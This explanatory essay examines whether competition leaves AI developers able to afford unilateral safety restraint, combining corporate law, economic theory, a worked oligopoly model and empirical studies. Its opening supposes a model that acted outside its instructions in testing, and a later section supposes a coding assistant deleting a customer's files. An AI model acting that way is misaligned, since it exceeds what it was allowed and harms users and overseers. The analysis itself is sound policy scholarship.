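# Product-market competition as a limit on unilateral corporate restraint

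## What does it mean to say that competition limits a company's restraint?

Product-market competition is the rivalry between companies that sell similar things to the same customers. It can limit what a company does for anyone other than its customers and investors. A company that takes on a cost its rivals avoid must charge more or earn less than they do, and it may lose its customers to them. This argument is old in economics and company law, and it now applies to the companies that build the most capable AI models. Some of these companies have promised to weigh the public good against profit.

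Suppose one of these companies has finished training a model. Its testers doubt that the model is safe, because in some trials it acted outside its instructions, and they want three more months to find out why. The company knows that a rival will release a model of about the same ability within weeks. If it waits, customers who would have bought its model can buy the rival's, and some will not come back. If it releases now, it keeps those customers but risks harm, possibly to people who have never used its products. Waiting would be restraint, which means giving up profit, speed or sales to reduce harm, beyond what law or customers require. It would also be unilateral, because the company has no assurance that the rival will wait too.

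Whether the company waits depends on law, motive and the market, which people often confuse in public debate. The law must allow the directors to hold the model back at their investors' expense, the people in control must want to, and the company must be able to pay for the delay and still compete with the rival afterwards. If any one of these conditions fails, the company will release the model, so the release alone does not show which one failed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the share prospectus of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as saying that the company will not slow the frontier of AI on its own. That position is equally consistent with a company that cannot afford to slow down alone, one whose leaders think that slowing alone achieves nothing, and one whose leaders would rather not slow at all.

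### What the law permits

Some well-known rulings support the common belief that US law obliges directors to maximise profit. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court declared that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. In *Revlon* (1986), a court in Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, ruled that a board selling control of its company must get the highest price for the stockholders. A later Delaware case, *eBay v. Newmark*, concerned the classified-advertising site craigslist, whose founders had used a takeover defence to try to hold off eBay, a minority shareholder they accused of pushing for more profit. The judge struck down the defence.

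In *Should Corporations Have a Purpose?*, the law professors Fisch and Solomon argue that these rulings apply more narrowly than their language suggests. *Revlon* and *eBay* arose from contests over control, where directors' own interests may conflict with those of shareholders. The *eBay* judge left craigslist's majority owners free to keep running the site with little effort to make money. Everyday decisions about products fall under the business judgment rule, which means a court will not substitute its judgment for that of directors who decide in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal stake. Most US states, though not Delaware, also have statutes that expressly let directors consider employees, customers and communities.

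Fisch and Solomon illustrate the point with Dick's Sporting Goods, a retailer that stopped selling guns in some of its stores after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Its chief executive expected the decision to cost $250 million and said he did not care. No shareholder sued, and Fisch and Solomon doubt that one could have won. Sales at the affected stores then grew. Nobody could have known that beforehand, and this uncertainty gives directors wide discretion, since they can nearly always present restraint as an investment in the company's reputation. Restraint is harder to defend legally when directors openly expect it never to pay off financially. Fisch and Solomon claim only "a plausible argument" that existing law allows directors to weigh other interests regardless of the effect on shareholder value.

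Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are both public benefit corporations (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*), and this legal form removes much of the remaining doubt. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors of such a company must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, gives that benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

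The balancing duty is easy to meet. A director satisfies it with any informed and disinterested decision, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of it. Directors owe no duty to the members of the public who are supposed to benefit. Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the duty, though in a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. This corporate form therefore protects directors who decide to delay a model, but it gives outsiders almost no legal means to challenge a release they think is too early.

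The Delaware Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) reports that stockholders sued over a financing that would raise the investors' holding from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%, complaining that the directors had not properly tested the market for better terms. The court dismissed the case and read the "sound judgment" test as ruling out only corporate waste. According to *Court of Chancery Holds "Revlon Duties" Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2026), it also held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have the *Revlon* duty to seek the best price. The dispute was about money, and no court has yet ruled on a safety decision by a public benefit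 corporation. Still, if a board need not seek the best price when it sells control of the company, it is hard to see how stockholders could stop it from holding back one product.

### Permission and motive

Directors who are legally permitted to show restraint won't necessarily do so. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic wrote that its public benefit form lets directors weigh the public's interests against profit but does not align their incentives with those interests. The company responded by creating a trust with the power to elect a majority of the board. The founders now also hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters.

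On November 19, 2026, the day the shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident in the safety of its systems. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message that Hindustan Times reproduced in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise is weak evidence of motive, because the company gives up little by making it that day. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in the Boston 25 News story that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Amodei also said that the listing had strengthened the company's finances and therefore its resolve. That claim belongs to the market question, and assessing it requires some accounting.

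### Margins, rent and slack

The table gives one year's results for an invented AI company.

| | $ million |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | 100 |
| Cost of serving customers | −40 |
| **Gross profit** | **60** |
| Research and training | −35 |
| Sales, administration and other overheads | −15 |
| **Operating profit** | **10** |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, which for an AI company is mostly compute (the chips, data centres and power that run its models). Here it is 60%. Operating margin is the share left after all running costs, including research and training, and here it is 10%. The gross margin overstates what the company could spend on safety, because $50 million of the $60 million left each year after serving customers already goes on developing the next model and running the business. The operating margin can understate it, because the company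 could cut some of the $35 million it spends on research and training if it were willing to fall behind.

The company can give away only part of the $10 million of operating profit. Suppose investors have put $60 million into the company and will take their money elsewhere unless it earns them 10% a year, or $6 million. The remaining $4 million is rent, meaning profit above what a firm needs to earn to stay in its market. Roe, in *Corporate Purpose and Corporate Competition*, uses the word in the same sense and includes profits from skill and invention as well as those from weak competition.

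Slack is the money a firm can spend on restraint and still survive, whether from current rents or cash already raised. Suppose the invented company holds $30 million in uncommitted cash. It can pay for a $4 million-a-year safety programme out of rent indefinitely. A $10 million-a-year programme would use up the rent and draw another $6 million a year from the cash, which would last five years. If a rival forces the company to cut its prices by 4% while unit sales and costs stay the same, revenue falls to $96 million, operating profit falls to $6 million, and the rent disappears. The company then has to pay for even the $4 million programme from its cash.

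A young company's rent and slack can differ greatly. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 but ended the quarter with $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Only part of that cash counts as slack, because the company had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months.

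### Safety for buyers and safety for strangers

Some safety measures earn back what they cost. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer bears the loss and has reason to pay more for a safer product or to leave. Company law can also give companies a reason to invest in safety. Fisch and Solomon recount *Marchand v. Barnhill*, in which the Delaware Supreme Court refused to dismiss a claim that the board of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell had failed to set up a food safety programme. The court observed that a company with a single product could thrive only if consumers were confident that the product was safe to eat.

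The guns at Dick's were a different case, because the chief executive was concerned about schoolchildren, who were not party to the sale. Economists call a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction an externality. The price a buyer will pay does not reflect a negative externality, so the company that causes it has no commercial reason to reduce it unless courts, regulators or public opinion provide one.

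Anthropic's prospectus warns of harm to users and to society. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes passages on the risks to users' mental health and on the possible need to withdraw or retrain a deployed model "at significant expense". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". A buyer would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, but one purchase hardly changes the risk, so even a frightened customer has little reason to pay extra for a model that reduces it.

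The line between buyers and strangers is not always clear. An employee may have to use a model that the employer chose, and a child may use one that a parent pays for. Liability can also turn harm to a stranger into a cost for the company. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) lists product liability and reputational damage among the risks in Anthropic's filing. A company can win customers with safety that buyers will pay for, so competition is no obstacle to it. Competition becomes an obstacle when neither buyers nor courts make a protection worthwhile for the company, and much of that protection is for strangers.

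### The companies and what they live on

A frontier AI company trains general AI models at or near the highest capability available. Some of these companies sell little else, while others belong to corporate groups with large older businesses.

| Company | Main sources of income |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Business customers, subscriptions, some advertising |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Businesses that pay per use, subscriptions |
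| Alphabet (Google, Gemini) | Search and other advertising, cloud computing |
| Meta | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram |
| Microsoft | Software, cloud computing |
| Amazon | Online retail, cloud computing, advertising |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI, Grok) | Satellite internet, rocket launches |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Online retail, cloud computing |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has another large business to fund its AI work, and both have relied on investors to cover their losses. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the amount of text and other data the models process. Muppidi and Hirsch add that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can cut their spending at any time.

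OpenAI has a broader base of users. About 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The Russian technology site iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said business customers still bring in most of its revenue, and that the company has sold advertising in ChatGPT since February 2026. The article also cautions against a simple comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

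The other companies in the table can cross-subsidize, or use the profits of one business to pay for another. They also have financial ties to the stand-alone companies they compete with. CNA reports that Google has committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, and that Anthropic has agreed to spend about $114.5 billion on Google's cloud services. A customer who switches from Claude to Gemini therefore helps one part of Google and hurts others.

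### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that a company without rents, meaning one that earns only what it needs to stay in its market, cannot sustain any costly restraint by itself. The claim must be about the long run, because a company without rents can still pay for restraint from its savings for a while. A single company would refute the claim if it had no rents, savings or outside support and still bore a real cost for years that its rivals avoided.

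The weak form of the claim is that companies with fewer rents tend to show less restraint. It allows for exceptions, so testing it requires comparisons across many companies or over time. Roe's position is closer to this form. He argues that costly social aims face more hurdles in competitive markets, and that pressure on a single firm in such a market cannot easily succeed. For the pressure to work, the burden has to fall on every firm in the industry, as a tax would.

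Neither form implies that a company with rents will spend them on safety, since its owners may prefer to keep the money. Even a clear link between profit and good conduct could have several explanations. Roe points out that large, visible rents attract political attention, and a firm may give up part of them to protect the rest. In that case the rents give the firm a motive for restraint as well as the means. Good conduct could also raise profit, as it may have at Dick's, where sales rose after a decision that looked like a sacrifice.

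If the strong form is true and the company with the doubtful model has neither rents nor savings, it cannot afford to wait, whatever its directors believe about the danger. Under the weak form, the question is how long it can afford to wait. It might be able to fund three weeks of further testing when its testers have asked for three months.

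## Why might a competitive market leave no money for costly commitments?

When companies in a market earn more than their investors require, others have reason to enter or expand. Supply grows, the price falls and the extra profit, which economists call rent, shrinks. In the textbook case of perfect competition, this continues until the price just covers every cost, including the investors' required return, and no rent is left. Economists have studied what this means for business conduct since the 1950s, although the earliest were not writing about ethics.

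### Survival by profit

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, asked what economists could predict if managers did not know which decisions would be profitable. He answered that the market keeps companies that make profits and eliminates those that make losses, whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one road. An observer who knows which road has petrol can predict where the traffic will continue. By the same logic, a company that accepts losses to protect strangers will run out of money even if it is right about the danger.

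A company needs positive profits to pass Alchian's test, but these can be well below the highest profits available. It also needs to outdo only its actual rivals. Alchian compared competition to a race that the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". A company could therefore keep an expensive commitment for decades if its rivals were wasteful or had made the same commitment. Its survival would be at risk once an efficient rival operated without that cost.

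According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of the origins of Alchian's article, evolutionary economists praise it as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit. The mainstream reading would leave firms less room for restraint than Alchian's own words do. The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian had not explained how successful behaviour persists and spreads, since rivals cannot easily learn from a success that nobody planned. He also argued that selection has limited effect where competition is weak.

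Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) describes employers with a "taste for discrimination", who willingly give up income to avoid hiring certain people. Suppose workers from one group earn $9 an hour because many employers shun them, while equally productive workers from another group earn $10. An employer who hires only the second group pays an extra dollar for every hour of work. A less prejudiced rival has lower costs, so it can cut its price or expand. If enough such rivals can grow without their unit costs rising, the prejudiced employer must accept a lower income or leave the market.

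In Becker's case, competition works against bad conduct, but an employer who paid the extra dollar for a good reason, such as refusing to hire children, would have the same cost disadvantage.

### Power and responsibility

Milton Friedman applied similar reasoning to social responsibility in a chapter of *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He argued that a seller in a competitive market has no appreciable power over the terms of trade, so it is hard to see what special responsibility the seller could have beyond obeying the law and following his own standards. A monopolist has visible power, and people naturally ask him to use it for social ends. Friedman rejected that demand because he thought business leaders had neither the knowledge nor the mandate to decide what the public interest required. He therefore objected to restraint by a monopolist on principle, and only his remarks about the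 competitive seller concern what a company can afford.

William Baumol extended the argument in *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue* (1991), written with Sue Anne Batey Blackman. He had helped develop the theory of contestable markets, which newcomers can enter and leave without losing what they invested. In such a market, even a single seller cannot keep its price above cost for long, because a newcomer would undercut it, take the profit and leave. A newcomer could also undercut a seller that charged more to pay for good works, so a company without current rivals may still lack rents. Baumol concluded that society should change the rules for all companies instead of urging individual ones to be virtuous. Few real markets are perfectly contestable, since newcomers usually spend money they cannot recover on equipment or research.

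### When profits fall but the company survives

Shleifer's *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) describes how competition can weaken restraint before a firm's survival is at stake. It assumes that owners value ethical conduct and treat it as a normal good, meaning they buy more of it as their incomes rise. Take a shoe manufacturer whose owner would rather not employ children. If a rival employs them and their labour is cheaper, even allowing for differences in productivity, the rival can lower its price. The first manufacturer must then match that price and earns less. In the extreme case, it has to hire children or close. In milder cases, it could still afford to refuse, but its owner is now poorer and less willing to pay for ethical conduct. Shleifer notes that his analysis is closely related to Becker's.

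Shleifer's account of corruption shows that competition between firms favours misconduct that saves money. When an importer bribes an official to reduce the tariff it owes, its costs fall, and competitors come under pressure to do the same. When an official demands a bribe for a permit to which a company is already entitled, the company's costs rise, so competitors have no need to copy it and the company has a reason to complain to the police. Shleifer adds that competition for official posts can spread both kinds of bribery where officials have to buy them, because the people who will collect the most bribes can offer the most.

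Shleifer thinks moral pressure works better on companies that earn rents. Protesters could persuade Nike not to use child labour because its brand name earned it rents. Rich universities can resist commercial ventures for longer than poor ones because their endowments, built from past gifts, give them slack. But he thinks competition for staff and students is so strong that, even at rich universities, moral pressure can at best delay the move into such ventures.

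Shleifer is nevertheless optimistic about the long run. Competition makes societies richer, and richer people are more willing to pay for ethical conduct and for the enforcement of laws against unethical conduct. Their ideas of what is ethical may also improve. But he is predicting change across whole societies over long periods, which doesn't help a company that loses its customers this year. Shleifer himself doubts that subcontractors who refuse to hire children could survive until public opinion shifted in their favor.

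### Roe on rents and corporate purpose

Roe, a law professor at Harvard, uses the price of a ton of steel to explain the link between rents and restraint. A mill pays $600 for raw material and $300 for labour, and its investors require $100, so in a competitive market it charges $1,000. Suppose campaigners persuade it to adopt a programme that costs $50 a ton. Buyers will not pay $1,050 while other mills charge $1,000. If the mill keeps charging $1,000, it must take the $50 from someone, but its suppliers can sell elsewhere, its workers can leave, and new investors will not accept half the usual return. The mill may keep running until its equipment wears out, but then it cannot raise enough money for replacements.

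A monopolist with the same costs might charge $1,120 and earn $120 of rent on each ton. It can spend $50 on the programme, keep $70, and still pay its suppliers, workers and investors in full. Roe concludes that the same campaign could fail in a competitive industry and succeed in one with large rents. He makes an exception for programmes that earn back their cost, for example by motivating employees or attracting customers. He calls his approach a supply-side view of corporate purpose because he asks whether companies can provide what the public wants, while other writers had asked why the public wanted more from them.

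Roe's thesis does not depend on where the rents come from. Many economists believe that competition in the United States has weakened. Others think that it has become fiercer and that the winners take more of the market. A company may win because it has a better product or a patent, because its unit costs fall as it grows, or because people want to use the same network as everyone else. In each case the winner can charge well above its running costs and has more freedom than an ordinary competitor for as long as its lead lasts. High profits are therefore poor evidence that a company has faced little competition, and a rival may still overtake it.

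A high price relative to running costs is also weak evidence of rent. Roe reports that some economists think companies now spend more in advance on factories, patents and organisation, so they need a wide margin just to recover the investment. Once a company has spent the money, others can push it to accept a smaller margin. The steel mill would rather sell at $900 than close, because $900 covers its material and labour and it cannot recover the cost of its furnace. Similarly, campaigners can press an established company to spend the return on its past investments. It can do so until it needs new equipment, and companies that expect such pressure may decide not to invest at all.

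### A worked example

A simple model shows how quickly a firm's ability to pay for restraint shrinks as the number of rivals grows. Several firms sell an identical product. Each decides how much to produce, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Each unit costs 40 to make, and each firm also has a fixed cost of 100 a year, which includes its investors' required return. Only one firm accepts an extra cost of *s* on every unit, perhaps for a safer process that buyers do not value.

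When a firm sells one more unit, it gains the price minus the unit cost, but it also lowers the price by 1 on every unit it already sells. The firm stops expanding when the gain equals the loss, which happens when its output equals its margin per unit. Its profit before fixed cost is margin times output, so it always equals the square of output. If the price is 60 and the unit cost is 40, the firm sells 20 units and earns 20 × 20 = 400 before fixed cost.

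With *n* firms in the market and a price of *P*, each ordinary firm sells *P* − 40 and the restrained firm sells *P* − 40 − *s*. Total output is therefore *n*(*P* − 40) − *s*. Since the price is 100 minus total output,

*P* = (100 + 40*n* + *s*) / (*n* + 1).

Subtracting the restrained firm's unit cost of 40 + *s* gives its margin, which is also its output:

(60 − *ns*) / (*n* + 1).

The firm must sell at least 10 units to cover its fixed cost of 100, because 10 × 10 = 100. Setting its output equal to 10 and solving for *s* gives the largest extra cost it can survive, 50/*n* − 10.

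| Number of firms | Price with no restraint | Each firm's profit after fixed cost | Largest extra unit cost one firm can survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70 | 800 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 300 | 15 |
| 3 | 55 | 125 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 52 | 44 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The extra cost hurts the restrained firm directly and also by shifting sales to its rival. With two firms and no restraint, each sells 20 units at a price of 60 and earns 300. If one firm accepts an extra cost of 3 per unit, it cuts its output to 18 units, its rival expands to 21, and the price rises only to 61. The restrained firm's profit falls by 76, to 224, compared with a loss of 60 if output and price had stayed the same. Its rival's profit rises by 41. At an extra cost of 15 per unit, the restrained firm sells 10 units and just breaks even, while its rival sells 25 and earns 525.

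With five firms, each firm still sells a unit for 50 that costs 40 to make, a gross margin of 20%. The whole margin goes to covering the fixed cost, which leaves nothing to pay for restraint. If one firm accepted an extra cost of 2 per unit, it would sell 8.3 units a year and fall about 31 short of covering its fixed cost.

The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions. The number of firms is only a rough guide to how hard they compete, and Roe observes that three firms may compete as hard as six. If two firms sold identical products and competed by setting prices, the one without the extra cost could charge slightly less than the restrained firm's unit cost and take every customer. If their products differed, some buyers would stay with the restrained firm at a higher price, and it would have more room to bear the extra cost than the table suggests.

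### Owners and investors who accept less

The fixed cost of 100 in the example includes a return to investors, and some investors may not insist on it. Suppose this return is 36 and the owners are willing to forgo it. The firm then needs to cover only 64, so it can survive by selling 8 units. In a market of five firms, it can now bear an extra cost of 2.4, almost as much as an ordinary firm could bear in a market of four.

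Cheap capital would also help Roe's steel mill. If the mill needs $1,000 of capital for each ton it sells in a year and can offer only $50 a year in return, investors who require 10% will supply just $500, while investors who accept 5% will supply the full amount. Employees can also help by accepting lower pay. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, model the income both groups forgo as a reduction in an ethical firm's costs.

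Such support means that a company may be able to afford more than its accounts show. It does not refute the strong form of the claim about rents, which concerns companies without outside help. How long the support lasts depends on who owns the company and how much new capital it needs. A foundation may accept a low return indefinitely, but a company that has to double its capital every year may soon run out of patient investors.

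Selling shares to ordinary investors also makes restraint harder, because they pay for the company's rents in advance. Roe gives the example of a share that carries a claim to $120 of rent a year. If investors require a 10% return, a buyer will pay an extra $1,200 for the share and will object if the managers spend the rent on something else. The company can still raise new money after disappointing its shareholders, as long as it can credibly promise a competitive return on the new investment. It could therefore survive the restraint, but its managers might lose their jobs.

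### Efficient companies

A company can also earn rents in a crowded market by having lower costs than its rivals. If one of the five firms in the earlier example can make the product for 35 instead of 40, it can spend the difference of 5 on restraint and still break even, as the others do. With four firms, it could spend up to 7.5 on restraint, three times as much as a firm without the cost advantage.

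Because of this exception, a particular company can earn high profits even in a very competitive industry. The typical company may have nothing to spare while the leader could pay for substantial commitments. The leader can do so only until its rivals learn to match its costs, and it may need to spend part of its rent on staying ahead.

### Does stronger competition make owners less ethical?

Dewatripont and Tirole dispute the idea that falling profits generally lead to worse conduct. Suppose a company could stop making a misleading claim about its product, but would have to cut its price by $2 to keep the same number of customers. Its owner values preventing the harm from the claim at $3 per unit sold. The owner will choose honesty whether the margin is $20 or competition has reduced it to $5, because in both cases honesty costs $2 a unit and is worth $3 a unit to the owner. The price cut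 would leave a margin of $18 in the first case and $3 in the second.

Competition makes customers quicker to leave an honest seller, which is the effect critics of markets usually have in mind. But it also lowers profit margins, so the seller loses less money with each customer who leaves. Dewatripont and Tirole prove that the two effects cancel out exactly, provided that companies are free to adjust their prices, owners care about harm in proportion to the amount they sell, and the cost of better conduct also rises in proportion to sales. The result holds whether companies compete by setting prices or, as in the worked example, by choosing quantities.

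Dewatripont and Tirole disagree with Shleifer because they make a different assumption about how owners respond to becoming poorer. Shleifer assumes that owners become less willing to pay for ethical conduct when profits fall, whereas in Dewatripont and Tirole's model the owner always trades a dollar of profit against the same amount of harm. Their assumption seems more plausible for a large company with many shareholders, none of whom depends on it for a living, than for a family whose workshop is its only income.

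The result also depends on how a restraint's cost varies with output. A testing programme that costs $1 million adds $1 a unit for a company that sells a million units and $4 a unit for one that sells 250,000. If new rivals reduce each company's sales, the programme becomes more expensive relative to the harm it prevents. Dewatripont and Tirole acknowledge that their result need not hold when costs do not rise in proportion to output, though it survives in some of these cases. For example, if competition sharpens without changing how much each company sells, the cost per unit stays the same.

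The cancellation no longer holds once a company makes a loss. If the margin in the example were only $1, the honest seller would lose $1 on every unit. The owner might still think honesty worth the loss but could not continue without outside money. Dewatripont and Tirole find that when customers prefer the less ethical product, intense competition can force highly ethical companies and non-profits to copy less scrupulous rivals. They recommend protecting these organisations from such competition without changing competition policy in general.

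Their work therefore weakens the claim that every loss of profit reduces restraint, but it supports the claim that companies without rents cannot afford restraint. In an industry with large fixed costs, a company may reach the limit of what it can afford sooner than their model implies, because the model's break-even test compares the price only with the cost of each unit. In the five-firm example, the firms would pass that test with 10 a unit to spare, but fixed costs leave them with nothing.

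### Costs that every company bears

A company can bear a larger cost if its rivals must bear it too. In the example with four firms, a firm that bears an extra cost of 2.5 a unit alone only just breaks even. If all four bear it, the price rises from 52 to 54, so buyers pay 2 of the 2.5. Each firm then sells 11.5 units and earns 32 after its fixed cost, down from 44 without the extra cost. The largest cost the four firms can bear together is 10 a unit, four times what one could bear alone. With three firms, the limit is 20 if all bear the cost and 6.7 if only one does. With two, it is 30 and 15.

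Roe describes how investors, rather than a law or tax, could impose a common cost on competitors. Large investment funds own shares in most listed companies, including direct competitors. If campaigners persuaded these funds to demand the same standard from every company in an industry, no company would lose customers to the others by complying. Roe compares the arrangement to a cartel with the funds as its ringmaster. It would fail if a company outside the funds' reach could enter the market without the extra cost.

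Even a cost that every company bears can drive out companies that have no rents. If a new standard added 5 a unit to the costs of all five firms in the five-firm market, each would earn 84 before its fixed cost of 100, and one would eventually leave. The remaining four would then sell 11 units each at a price of 56 and earn 21 each after all costs. The industry would meet the standard, but buyers would pay 6 more a unit than before.

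## Do firms in other industries behave better when they are more profitable or face fewer rivals?

Companies with many rivals usually earn less than those with few, but researchers who study corporate conduct have mostly examined profits and competition separately. Some compare companies, or the same company in different years, by how much money they have. Others count a company's rivals or track what happens when a new one arrives. The evidence on money is more consistent than the evidence on rivals.

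### Airline accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin the year before, because a crash itself lowers profit. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her sample, had about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, this meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

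Good managers might both earn more profit and prevent more crashes, in which case profit would not be what makes airlines safer. Rose tested this by comparing each airline with its own long-run average, and the link between profit and safety became stronger. Permanent differences in management cannot explain that result, although a change of managers could.

Rose's estimates imply that the same rise in margin would reduce accidents by about 14% to 19% at small airlines, but she found no clear effect at the largest ones. She suggests this may be because large airlines can borrow more easily, or because federal inspectors leave them less freedom to skimp on safety. Her estimates are imprecise because accidents are rare, and in her main model the overall effect falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

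BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's later analysis of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their recent level, and least safe when close to their profit goal. A shortage of money cannot explain why the airlines with the worst results were safer than those near their goal. Managers close to a target may be tempted to cut safety spending to reach it, even when the airline could afford to keep paying.

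### Injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched government injury records from 25,380 US workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by 22 cents for each dollar of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. The average workplace had 353 employees and about 15 injuries a year, so the increase was slightly less than one injury per workplace.

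Debt may rise for reasons that also cause injuries, such as rapid growth or poor management. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed a company's cash without making its work more or less dangerous:

- In 2004, a US tax holiday let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2008, the credit crisis hurt companies that had large debts falling due that year.
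- When oil prices rose, oil producers had more money to spend at their workplaces outside the oil business.

Injuries fell at companies that gained cash and rose at those that lost it. The estimated effect of a typical change in cash flow on injuries was 8.7% for the tax holiday, 11.9% for the credit crisis and 8.4% for oil prices.

Each test has a weakness. The companies with large debts falling due in 2008 already differed from the others before the crisis. Only 19 companies gained from higher oil prices. The tax-holiday result is no longer statistically significant in the main model when workplaces are compared only with others in the same industry. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that a hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated events.

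Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that safety worsens after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors gain more control over how it spends.

Workplace safety is an imperfect test of restraint, because injuries also cost the employer money. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate this cost at about $99,000 per injury, including higher wages for dangerous work and lost production, though they warn that the figure rests on many assumptions. Some of the companies that cut safety spending probably gave up later profit to save cash. If a cash shortage stops companies from funding safety measures that would eventually earn back their cost, it is probably an even greater obstacle to measures that would never earn it back.

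### Pollution

Pollution is closer to the kind of harm that restraint is meant to reduce, since the people who live near a factory are usually not its customers or employees. In *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, Xu and Kim (2022) used official records of toxic chemicals released by US companies from 1990 to 2014. They studied three changes that made it easier for companies to raise or spend money: the 2004 tax holiday, rises in the value of property that companies could borrow against, and periods when money flowing into investment funds pushed up a company's share price. In each case, toxic releases fell, with reductions ranging from 8% to 18%.

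In a summary of their work for an investors' association, Xu and Kim estimate that financial constraints led the average company to spend $7.14 million a year less on reducing pollution. They put the resulting cost to society at $428 million, but this figure is rough because it assumes that each dollar cut from that spending causes $60 of damage, a ratio taken from a government study of the Clean Air Act.

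The law affected where companies spent the money they had for pollution control. They moved it to areas that failed national air-quality standards, where regulators watched them closely and penalties were high. Companies released 30% less pollution in those areas and did less to control it elsewhere. Small polluters, which attract less attention from regulators, reacted more strongly to financial constraints than large ones. This resembles Rose's finding that profit mattered most for small airlines.

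Other studies find similar results when firms' money comes from different sources. *Financial constraints and corporate environmental responsibility* (Goetz, 2018) finds that toxic emissions fell at plants whose parent companies gained most from a change in US monetary policy. *Access to Debt and Corporate Environmental Performance* (Gong and Wang, 2023) finds the same after legal changes in some US states made borrowing easier.

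### Social spending during the dot-com boom

In the late 1990s, enthusiasm for internet companies raised share prices across the market, so even companies with no connection to the internet could sell shares on good terms. Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman (2012), in *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness*, used the boom to test whether easier finance makes companies more generous. They identified which large US companies outside the technology sector had been short of finance in 1991 and 1992, then followed the social responsibility scores of all the companies. A rating firm added points for conduct such as charitable giving and subtracted points for problems such as toxic emissions.

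Companies that were short of finance usually scored lower on social responsibility. They roughly caught up with the others during the boom from 1996 to 2000, then fell behind again. A steady trend, such as a growing fashion for social responsibility, could explain the rise but not the fall. Hong and colleagues also found that the scores responded more to easier finance than spending on equipment or research did, which suggests that companies treat social responsibility as something they can postpone.

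The scores are a crude measure. A company can gain a point by giving to charity in an unusual way, which is weak evidence of whether it would delay a dangerous product. The study is also a working paper that had not gone through peer review.

Rusinova and Wernicke (2016), in *Access to Finance and Corporate Social Responsibility*, also conclude that a company's finances affect its social spending. But they rely on the 2004 tax holiday, which Cohn and Wardlaw also use in part, as do Xu and Kim. The agreement between the three studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they could all share the same error if the multinationals that gained from the holiday were already changing in some other way.

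### When high profits make safety more expensive

Profits can also rise because demand for a company's product grows. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied US metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When prices rose, the mines had more money, but injuries and safety violations increased substantially. Injuries fell when price changes gave mines more cash without making extra production more valuable.

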